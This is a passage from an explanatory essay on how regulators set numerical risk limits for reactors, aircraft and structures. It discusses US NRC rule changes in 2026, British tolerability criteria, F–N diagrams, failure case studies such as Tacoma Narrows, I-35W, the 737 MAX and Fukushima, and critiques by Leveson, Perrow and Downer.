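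Steam explosions are harder to rule out. Molten fuel that drops into water can boil it so fast that the blast damages the containment. Even after decades of research, the IAEA does not think this can be excluded for every accident in which fuel might fall into water. It prefers designs that keep molten fuel out of water, such as those that cool the vessel from outside or catch the fuel in a separate basin. Some boiling water reactors, however, have a pool directly below the vessel, into which molten fuel could fall.

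Designers must add any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable, even when the calculated probability of a release is low. That probability must cover all accident sequences combined. If a country's target for large releases is one per million reactor-years, 20 sequences at one per 10 million each would together be twice the target. By contrast, aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition separately.

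"Practical elimination" is an unfortunate name, because a reader could easily think it means an accident is impossible. The IAEA treats such accidents as still possible and requires emergency plans even for a plant whose designers have practically eliminated every early or large release.

### Counting cores and deaths

In 1986, the US NRC adopted goals to limit the harm from reactors. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. If 5 people in 10,000 die in ordinary accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the goals allow a reactor to add up to 5 prompt deaths per 10 million people and 2 cancer deaths per million people a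 year.

Checking a plant against these goals directly would require analysts to predict the wind, the evacuation and the dose to each neighbour, so they generally use two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel, which analysts can work out from the plant's own equipment and procedures. Large early release frequency includes only those accidents that also release enough radioactive material, early enough, to kill people nearby before they can get away.

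The goals can be turned into limits on these frequencies. Suppose a large early release would kill 1 in 20 of the people living within a mile. To keep their risk below 5 in 10 million a year, such releases must happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years:

(5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 0.05 = 10⁻⁵.

If the containment would fail early in one core-damage accident out of ten, the core damage frequency could be as high as 1 in 10,000. A better containment would allow a higher frequency. But the IAEA does not accept the strength of one layer of protection as a reason to give up another, so a better containment would not justify weaker cooling.

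The weakness of core damage frequency as a measure of harm is that it counts Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as one damaged core each, even though Chernobyl released far more radioactive material. The second measure distinguishes the two accidents, but it is harder to estimate because analysts must also predict how a containment would behave in conditions that hardly any containment has experienced.

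### The American rules in late 2026

Many of the US rules behind these limits are now changing. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations. One of the order's aims is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

One large change began earlier, with a 2019 law under which the NRC wrote Part 53, a set of licensing rules that applicants can use instead of the older ones. NRC's *Issuance of a Federal Register Notice Requesting Comments on Proposed Rule* describes the framework as risk-informed and "technology-inclusive", meaning that it should suit reactors that do not use water as a coolant. For such reactors, a limit on the oxidation of zirconium tubes may have no meaning. Part 53 is now among the NRC's regulations.

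In October 2026 the agency amended it, along with the older rules, to let applicants reuse test data from reactors built under military and Energy Department programmes. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify how their reactor differs from the one tested. Supporters, including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the old path slow and expensive. Critics worried that the other departments' risk levels and containment rules differ from the NRC's, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC promises to review the evidence independently, but it is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency's most experienced people were leaving and that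 "interns and fellows" would replace them.

The NRC took two further measures in November. It set strict deadlines for hearings on disputed licences, which apply to proceedings announced from December 3 (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)). It also narrowed the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to what the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. That change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless it draws significant objections (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The measures affect who checks whether a plant meets the dose limits and how long they have to do so, but don't change the limits.

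The dispute over radiation is about doses far below those of any serious accident. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no level that is entirely safe. Under this "linear no-threshold" model, reducing even a small dose lowers the risk. Operators must therefore keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the limits. ALARA is close to Britain's ALARP. According to AIP, Trump said in his order that the model lacked a "sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA.

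The NRC's proposal would keep the model but drop ALARA. The agency considered setting a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, but concluded that the science did not support one (Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026)). The basic dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same, and operators would take stricter precautions as doses approached those limits.

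Supporters of the change argue that "reasonably" has no fixed meaning. The NRC says this has led to excessive caution and left room for inconsistent enforcement. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, told Boston 25 News that ALARA had been a "moving target". Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues that designers of new reactors need to know in advance how much shielding they must provide. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says plants will keep reducing doses anyway. Work in areas of higher radiation is slow and expensive, which gives them a reason to do so.

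Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists agrees with the NRC about the model but thinks the model undermines the agency's proposal. If every dose carries some risk, he argues, the NRC would be exposing workers and the public to more cancer-causing radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)). He also objects to a looser rule on routine discharges. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) also describes an increase in the dose limits for discharges. But David Garmon of the NRC's staff says the new figure of 25 millirem is only the point at which a plant must report its discharges, and that it would still have to monitor and record them "down to zero" (ASNT (2026)).

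Lyman's argument is stronger on logic. A common estimate is that 1 rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer. By that estimate, someone who received the full public limit of 100 millirem every year would add about 5 in 100,000 to their risk each year, which is 25 times the 2 in a million that the NRC's goal allows. The comparison is a little unfair, because the limit protects the most exposed person while the goal is an average over everyone within ten miles. Still, the limit alone does not explain why the risk has been so low. Actual doses are far below the limit, partly because operators have had to keep reducing them.

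The harm from the change depends on whether doses rise, and the NRC expects them to stay far below the limits. If they do, the benefit may be modest too, since the agency estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. The effect could be larger in new reactors, whose designers might install less shielding if they only have to meet a fixed limit. The public comment period closed on August 31, 2026, and the rule was apparently still not final in late November.

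## Where do the numerical limits come from?

Regulators and code committees have mostly set their numerical limits by matching past accident rates, by comparing a risk with risks people already run, by weighing the cost of more safety against the lives it would save, or by requiring lower probabilities for accidents that kill more people. They often combine these methods.

### Matching the past

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour started from the accident record of the 1960s. Civil engineers have used their own record similarly. *Risk Curve*, from the online textbook of the Dutch university TU Delft, describes a graph of the estimated risks of existing projects. If those projects are safe enough, a line based on their risks can serve as the test for new ones.

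Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, object that basing limits on past risks assumes both that people accepted those risks and would accept them again, and that they understood them. They think neither assumption is generally true. Old records also go out of date. At the 1960s rate of one severe accident per million flight hours, 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours each a year would have 30 such accidents annually, which passengers would hardly accept now.

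### The risks people already run

In 1986, after a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing it, whereas they take an "acceptable" risk more or less as it is.

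| Yearly risk of death | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should bear for much of a career | Hardly any large group of workers, in any industry, bears more |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying on the roads |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a new nuclear power station | The head of an inquiry into the Hinkley Point plant proposed it, and HSE thought it achievable |
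| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of a fatal electric shock at home |

HSE would rule out an activity whose risk is above the upper limits, whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. Between those limits and 1 in a million, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses this framework for British reactors.

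The upper limits have little effect in practice. In 1999–2000 about 1 worker in 15,000 died in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,000 in construction, according to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*. Some jobs in those industries were more dangerous than the average, but the average risks were still far below the upper limits, so ALARP usually determines how far employers must reduce risk.

The limits also depend on whether people chose the risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* sets out a Dutch method in which the tolerable yearly risk of death is 1 in 100 for mountain climbers, 1 in 10,000 for drivers and 1 in a million for people living near a factory. The regulator has to judge how voluntary each risk is, and a tenant who can't afford to move might disagree that living near a factory is a choice.

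### What preventing a death is worth

In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is therefore not the price of a particular person's life. HSE doubled it for cancer, which it believed people would pay more to avoid.

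Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 50 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. On average, the valve would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth £5,000 a year, or £200,000 over 40 years without discounting. Under ALARP's test of gross disproportion, the operator would find it hard to justify refusing a valve that cost £300,000, but easy to justify refusing one that cost £20 million.

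The JCSS targets for buildings also come from cost-benefit calculations, done for simple example structures. The results depend on which costs the analyst includes. Griesmeyer and Okrent give the example of fossil-fuel power stations, where building taller chimneys protected the neighbours more cheaply than removing more sulphur from the smoke. But the sulphur then stayed in the air longer and fell as acid rain far away.

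### When many people die at once

The calculation for the valve treats 50 deaths in one explosion as no worse than 50 separate deaths. Many people think the single explosion is worse, and a large accident can also ruin a district or an industry.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, proposed a limit that depended on the size of the accident. He drew it as a line on a graph of radioactive releases against their frequency, so that the larger a release was, the rarer it had to be. Beattie (1975) assumed that a reactor met Farmer's limit, calculated the highest risk to any individual, and suggested that it would be negligible. The line marks what is unacceptable. In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Lindell warned against the common mistake of reading such lines as showing how likely accidents are.

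Many regulators now use F–N diagrams, which show the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit on such a diagram usually has the form

F ≤ C ÷ N^α.

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1 and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. An α of 2 therefore reflects an aversion to large accidents.

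The Dutch limit for hazardous plants has a C of 1 in 1,000 a year and an α of 2. A plant where a fire could kill 10 people once in 200,000 years and an explosion could kill 100 once in 5 million years would exceed it. Accidents with 10 or more deaths would have a combined frequency of 5.2 in a million a year, which is within the limit of 10 in a million. But the explosion's frequency would be 0.2 in a million, and the limit for 100 or more deaths is 0.1 in a million. With an α of 1, the plant would pass easily.

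Another plant, where an accident kills one person every 1,000 years, would just meet the Dutch limit. On average it would kill about 14 times as many people as the plant that failed to meet it. Whether that is sensible depends on how much worse it is for 100 people to die in one accident than in 100 separate ones, and regulators have reached very different answers. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter.

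*Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, questions the merits of such a restrictive limit. The two limits aren't quite equivalent, though. Dutch authorities may approve a plant that exceeds their limit if they justify the decision, and British operators must still apply ALARP when the risk is below HSE's limit.

### Why one in a billion is not the strictest limit

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the two American reactor figures in this table. The others appeared in earlier sections.

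| Outcome | Unit | Limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition on an airliner | Per flight hour, for each condition | 1 in a billion | FAA, using a British calculation |
| Core damage in a reactor | Per reactor-year, all causes | 1 in 10,000 | NRC |
| Large radioactive release | Per reactor-year, all causes | 1 in a million | NRC |
| Collapse of an ordinary building | Per building per year | 1 in 100,000 | JCSS, as a suggestion |
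| Collapse of a critical bridge after a ship hits it | Per bridge per year | 1 in 10,000 | AASHTO |

Aviation's limit seems by far the strictest only because it is set per flight hour and for one failure condition at a time. If an airliner has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is 3 in 10,000 per year, which is three times looser than the limit for core damage and 30 times looser than the limit for an ordinary building.

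This ranking isn't fair either, because an airliner catastrophe usually kills most of the people on board, whereas the core damage at Three Mile Island did very little harm to the public. Structural targets also look about 50 times looser when engineers state them for a 50-year life instead of a single year.

Structural engineers and aircraft manufacturers mostly leave human error out of their calculations, whereas nuclear analysts try to estimate operators' mistakes. HSE thought designers could keep the mistakes nobody can quantify from raising the chance of a large release tenfold or more.

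### How the limits compare with the record

The world has about 400 power reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage every year, there should be one such accident every 25 years, or about two between 1979 and 2026. There were three major accidents in that period: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011.

Three accidents are not very surprising when the expected number is two, since three or more would happen about 30% of the time. If the worldwide average had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore compatible with the American limit for core damage but not with a limit ten times stricter. New reactors may do better than the older designs that make up most of the record.

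Large releases have been much more frequent than the American limit would allow. At a chance of 1 in a million a year for each reactor, 400 reactors should produce one large release every 2,500 years. Chernobyl and Fukushima were 25 years apart, though neither plant was subject to American rules.

For aircraft, the comparison is more encouraging. At a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour, system failures in a fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would cause three catastrophes a year. HSE figures for the UK from 1991 to 2000 show one death in air accidents for every 125 million passenger journeys. If a journey lasts two hours and a catastrophe kills everyone on board, aircraft at the limit would kill one passenger in every 5 million journeys. The actual risk, from all causes, was one twenty-fifth of that. However, one decade in one country is a small sample, and a single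 crash of a full airliner would have made the figure much worse.

TU Delft puts a person's yearly risk of dying in a building's structural failure at about 1 in 10 million, or roughly two deaths a year among the Netherlands' 17 million people. If a country of that size had 5 million buildings, each with exactly the JCSS target failure probability for an ordinary building, 1 in 100,000 per year, 50 would collapse every year. Those collapses would very likely kill more than two people, so most buildings are presumably much stronger than the target requires.

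### Collapse rates on paper

Engineers call probabilities of structural failure "notional" because the figures describe a building as designed rather than as built. Cautious assumptions can make the calculated risk too high, and mistakes can make it too low.

Suppose every building in a town has a calculated chance of collapse of 1 in 100,000 a year, but one in 1,000 contains a gross error that raises its chance to 1 in 100. The average is then about 2 in 100,000, and errors cause about half of all collapses. If the town required a calculated chance ten times lower, the average would fall only to 1.1 in 100,000. After that, checking drawings and inspecting sites would prevent far more collapses than adding steel.

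Notional figures are still useful for comparing designs. If two roof designs are equally prone to mistakes, and engineers use the same assumptions for both, the one with the lower calculated probability of failure is probably safer, even if both numbers are wrong. HSE similarly argues that analysts can often tell which of two nuclear plants is better protected against operators' misunderstandings without being able to predict how often these will happen. But Griesmeyer and Okrent warn that if analysts are more cautious about one option than another, the comparison may favour the wrong one.

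### Who decides

In nuclear power and aviation, government agencies usually define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that they stay within it. For structures, more groups share the decisions. Committees of engineers write the codes, national authorities adopt them and can set minimum levels, and in the United States a bridge's owner decides whether the bridge counts as critical.

Some experts treat a limit as something to discover. In the approach TU Delft describes, accident statistics result from society's long balancing of costs and benefits, so analysts can infer from them how much risk people accept. Griesmeyer and Okrent object that the statistics also depend on what people knew, how expensive the hazard was to control, and whether those who benefited had more political power than those at risk. Surveys aren't neutral either, because the wording and order of the questions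 can change the answers.

The history of HSE's limit for 50 deaths supports the view that limits are political choices. The limit is based on a study of the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Analysts estimated the risk of a major accident there, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the plants had made improvements. HSE then used that decision about one place to set a general limit for major industrial sites.

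Governments also act on risks well within the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run such activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. This may have been rational, because parents may reasonably expect more care from people paid to look after their children.

Experts still have to work out what a limit would cost and whether anyone could check it. But HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks, which seems right. A choice is harder to leave to the public when it looks like part of the engineering. For example, aviation's limit would be one in 10 billion if British regulators had assumed 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft instead of 100.

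## What happens when the definition of failure is wrong?

Even the strictest limit protects people only from failures that somebody has listed, calculated and ranked correctly. Official investigations of two bridges, an airliner and a nuclear plant show how each of these steps can go wrong, and how designers can prepare for a smaller disaster than the one that happens.

### Tacoma Narrows: a missing failure mode

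The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on July 1, 1940, with a main span of 2,800 feet. Its designers had checked that it could carry its traffic and withstand the steady sideways push of the wind, but not whether the wind could make it oscillate.

An old rule of thumb might have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. According to American Heritage, designers had long kept a span to at most 150 times the depth of the girders or trusses that stiffened its deck. The first design had stiffening 25 feet deep, a ratio of 112. Leon Moisseiff, a consulting engineer, argued that 8 feet was enough, which saved money but raised the ratio to 350. The state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency paying for most of the bridge sided with Moisseiff. He was right about the loads he had considered. But the old rule had also kept bridges stiff enough to resist oscillation, and nothing in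 his calculations showed that the new bridge would lose this protection.

The deck rippled in light winds from the start. Engineers did not think the motion threatened the structure, according to The Engineer. In effect, they were treating it as a serviceability failure. On November 7, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the ripple turned into a twist. The main span fell about an hour later, but nobody died.

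The deck's twisting changed the airflow around it, so the wind twisted it further with each swing. At 12 cycles a minute, a twist that grows 1% per cycle would double in about six minutes, even in a steady wind. Resonance, the common explanation, requires a push that matches the bridge's natural rhythm, and gusts are irregular. Engineers still debate the details. Federal investigators blamed the "random action of turbulent wind", which the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* calls ambiguous.

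*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) concluded that the bridge was well designed for all the static forces that engineers usually considered. The report also pointed out that wind had already wrecked much lighter suspension bridges, but that nobody had realised it could do the same to such a large one.

The replacement bridge at Tacoma, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep, giving it a span-to-depth ratio of 85. Othmar Ammann had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York with shallow solid girders like those of the first Tacoma bridge, and he had to add trusses to it. Designers of long bridges now routinely test models in wind tunnels.

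### I-35W: a calculation that nobody made

The designers of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis knew how its gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams of a truss, could fail. The rules required plates thick enough to keep the stress below 55% of the level at which steel permanently deforms. On August 1, 2007, 40 years after the bridge opened, some of the plates gave way and the main span fell into the Mississippi, killing 13 people.

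Investigators found that 24 of the plates were half an inch thick when they should have been about an inch. According to NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the original bridge's weight alone was enough to permanently deform parts of the worst plates.

The NTSB concluded that the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had never done the necessary calculations for these plates, although it had done them properly for others on the same bridge. The firm's staff checked and rechecked each other's calculations, but their procedure did not reveal that one was missing. State and federal officials studied the design closely enough to object to the lack of symmetry in a joint's rivets, but they did not check the strength of the plates.

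Engineers had later chances to find the error. The state recalculated the bridge's safe load in 1979 and again in the 1990s, but left out the gusset plates because engineers assumed the plates were stronger than the beams they joined. *FHWA Research and Technology Evaluation* (Edmiston, Merrefield and colleagues, 2016) found that there was no guidance on how to include them before the collapse. By 1999 some plates had visibly bowed, but an inspection engineer who noticed this believed it dated from the bridge's construction. Meanwhile, the state had set aside $1.5 million to reinforce 52 other parts against cracking, which played no role in the collapse.

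On the day of the collapse, a contractor had piled sand, gravel and equipment above the weak plates. The load on the critical beam was only about 5% above what its designers had allowed for, so plates of the proper thickness would have held easily. At the NTSB's request, the state later calculated whether the bridge should have been able to carry the pile, and concluded that it should have, because the calculation still left out the plates.

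In January 2008 the FHWA told states to include gusset plates when calculating the capacity of the country's 13,000 steel truss bridges. Guidance in 2009 set out five limit states to check for each plate. Researchers then tested 12 full-size connections, and NCHRP's *Proposed Changes to AASHTO Specifications* (2013) used the results to propose checks with a target reliability index of 3.5. The 2009 guidance had given an index of 4.5 for one failure mode, in which a block of steel tears out along the rivets. The proposal therefore loosened that check and allowed a calculated probability of failure about 70 times higher.

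These changes deal with gusset plates, but the next missing calculation may concern something else. Ten of the 14 state transportation departments that the NTSB surveyed had approved bridge designs that later proved deficient. The NTSB therefore also recommended that reviewers check that all the appropriate calculations have been done, as well as checking their accuracy.

### The 737 MAX: a failure ranked too low

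Boeing had considered the fault that destroyed two of its 737 MAX airliners. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing ranked an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it.

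This ranking made one sensor acceptable. If Boeing had ranked the condition as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design.

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the tail movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real flight, a faulty sensor would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, MCAS had activated repeatedly, even after the pilots corrected it.

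The NTSB found that the pilots did not react as Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed. It also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clearly telling manufacturers to consider several alerts occurring at once.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not corrected. It still let the aircraft keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. That decision also depended on an assumption about how many crews would respond correctly, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

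The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for testing assumptions about pilots, and to require similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. Manufacturers may still assume that pilots will respond correctly to a clear warning, so the accuracy of the ranking depends on their evidence for that assumption.

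### Fukushima: a boundary drawn too low

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was originally designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached a nearby port in 1960. Its owner, TEPCO, raised this figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. Four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The running reactors shut down as they should, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site to heights of up to about 15 metres. It wrecked the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling, disabled 12 of the 13 generators and soaked most of the switchboards. Two of the three reactors that had been running also lost their batteries, and all three melted down. The spare generators had been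 little help because most of them, or the switchboards they needed, were in basements that flooded at the same time.

A nine-metre wave would have destroyed the seawater pumps but left most of the generators and switchboards dry. A wave a few metres higher disabled nearly everything, so a moderate error in the estimated height led to a complete loss of protection. Nuclear engineers call this disproportionate increase in damage a "cliff-edge effect".

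TEPCO's engineers had calculated a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres in 2008, using a government forecast of where earthquakes might occur. The company asked for more research instead of acting on it. A Japanese parliamentary commission later called the accident man-made. But experts had disagreed about the forecast, and a court acquitted three former executives of negligence in 2019. Another company had been more cautious. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but it stood on ground nearly 15 metres high, and its reactors shut down safely.

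Japan's new nuclear regulator required all plants, including existing ones, to plan for a tsunami larger than any on record at the site, and to have watertight doors and mobile equipment in case water got in anyway. In the United States, the NRC ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators so that they could cool their fuel after a long loss of power. The American requirement may be more useful, because it applies whatever caused the power to fail and doesn't depend on predicting the height of a wave.

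### Leveson: accidents without a failed part

Stricter lists and better checks might have prevented all four disasters. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that such measures do not address a large class of accidents, in which every part works as specified but the combination is unsafe.

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, tilted slightly so that one main wheel touched first. Reverse thrust and the wing panels that help slow an aircraft are dangerous in the air, so a computer blocked them until its tests indicated that the aircraft had landed. One test was whether both main legs carried enough weight. Another was whether the wheels were spinning, but they were sliding on water. The computer kept the reverse thrust and panels blocked for nine seconds, until the other leg came down. It had followed its specification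 exactly, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. Its four steps might go as follows for reverse thrust.

1. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is people's lives, and the hazards include running out of runway and losing control in flight.
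2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The pilots command the computer, the computer commands the engines, and sensors on the wheels report back. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulator also belong in the diagram, because they set the pilots' training and the computer's rules.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for reverse thrust |
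|---|---|
| It is missing | The aircraft has landed but the computer blocks reverse thrust |
| It is present | The engines reverse in flight |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The engines reverse nine seconds after the first wheel touches |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Reverse thrust ends while the aircraft is still going too fast |

4. They look for reasons why each of these might happen. The computer might believe that a landed aircraft is still flying because one leg is in the air and the wheels are sliding.

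The result is a new requirement, such as accepting less weight on the wheels as proof of landing. The table also shows a conflict, because a computer that allows reverse thrust more readily after landing might also allow it in flight, and reverse thrust in flight destroyed the Lauda Air 767.

Defenders of the older methods can reply that aviation already does some of this, since its safety assessments start from the aircraft's functions and cover more than broken parts. STPA also gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to decide which of several hundred scenarios to deal with first. It still depends on an analyst realizing that the wheels might slide, which is much easier after the Warsaw accident. Leveson responds that probabilities for software and human decisions are mostly guesses. She also cites a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, in which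 only the analysts using STPA found the cause of a real incident that they had not been told about. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because it is a single trial reported by the method's inventor.

Her diagnosis has stronger support than her remedy. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute every failure of modern aircraft to mistakes in setting the safety requirements, and none to inadequate checking that the system met them. They presumably mean failures of computerised systems, because mechanical failures such as cracked engine discs still occur. Their main example is MCAS.

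### Perrow: accidents as normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have parts that interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning that one disturbance leads to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading light and a misleading gauge were each minor, but together they led trained operators to cut back the cooling.

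Perrow believed that adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He thought society should abandon nuclear power but could tolerate aircraft and try to improve them.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff can report mistakes or stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the Berkeley group's theory to fit better, but he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's better. Good organisation evidently reduces accidents, but the absence of a disaster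 doesn't prove that an organisation is safe.

A more serious weakness is that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. If a complex system has no accidents, a supporter can say that one is still to come. His theory also fits the four cases in this section rather poorly. The Minneapolis bridge fell because its plates were too thin, and one flood disabled Fukushima's safeguards. Perrow accepted that most accidents have ordinary causes like these. His point about safeguards is still useful, since the computer at Warsaw was itself a safeguard.

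### Downer: reasonable beliefs that were false

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues that every engineering calculation depends on beliefs about materials, loads and tests, and that some of these beliefs will be false even though engineers had good reasons to hold them. He calls the resulting failures "epistemic accidents".

His best-known example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had believed that a crack in the fuselage would open a small flap and let the pressure out safely, and it had tested this by cutting into a fuselage with blades. But this aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights and had many tiny cracks along one seam, which joined up before any flap could open.

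Downer argues that no calculation could have included the chance of this failure, because engineers who knew what to calculate would have changed the design. He develops the argument in *Rational Accidents* (2024), concluding that nobody can show through analysis and testing alone that a new technology is as reliable as aviation's limits require.

One good reply is that people often call a belief reasonable when somebody had grounds to doubt it. Boeing and the FAA had already warned airlines about the seams on older 737s, and the NTSB blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. TEPCO had itself calculated a 15.7-metre wave. Of the four cases, only Tacoma Narrows is close to an epistemic accident, and even there, earlier bridges had shown warning signs.

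The other reply is that engineers can protect people from errors they haven't identified. A safety factor of 1.5 gives some protection against a false theory as well as against an unexpected gust. Flight 243 landed with much of its roof missing, and all but one of the people on board survived. But such margins don't show how likely a theory is to be false, so they don't answer Downer's objection to the numbers.

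### What made flying safer

Flying has become much safer even though accidents are hard to foresee. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This 39-fold improvement means the risk halved about every nine years.

Perrow claimed only that accidents are inevitable, and the record suggests that we can infer little from that about how often they will happen. The improvement is hard to reconcile with reading him as saying that complex systems can't be made much safer. It is easier to reconcile with the views of Leveson and Downer, who both think that engineers can learn from accidents.

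Much of the improvement did come from learning. In Boeing's figures, the rate of fatal jet accidents fell fastest in the 1960s, before the United States introduced its general rule on failure probabilities in 1970. Many later gains came from reducing dangers that the rule doesn't cover. In December 1974, a working TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Collision warnings and training for sudden changes in wind also followed fatal accidents.

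However, service experience can't fully explain why new aircraft do well from the start. The Boeing 777, Boeing's first airliner with computerised flight controls, entered service in 1995, and no 777 was lost in an accident for more than 12 years. Analysis before it entered service deserves some of the credit. Downer would give most of it to experience with earlier airliners, because manufacturers change their designs slowly and keep what has worked.

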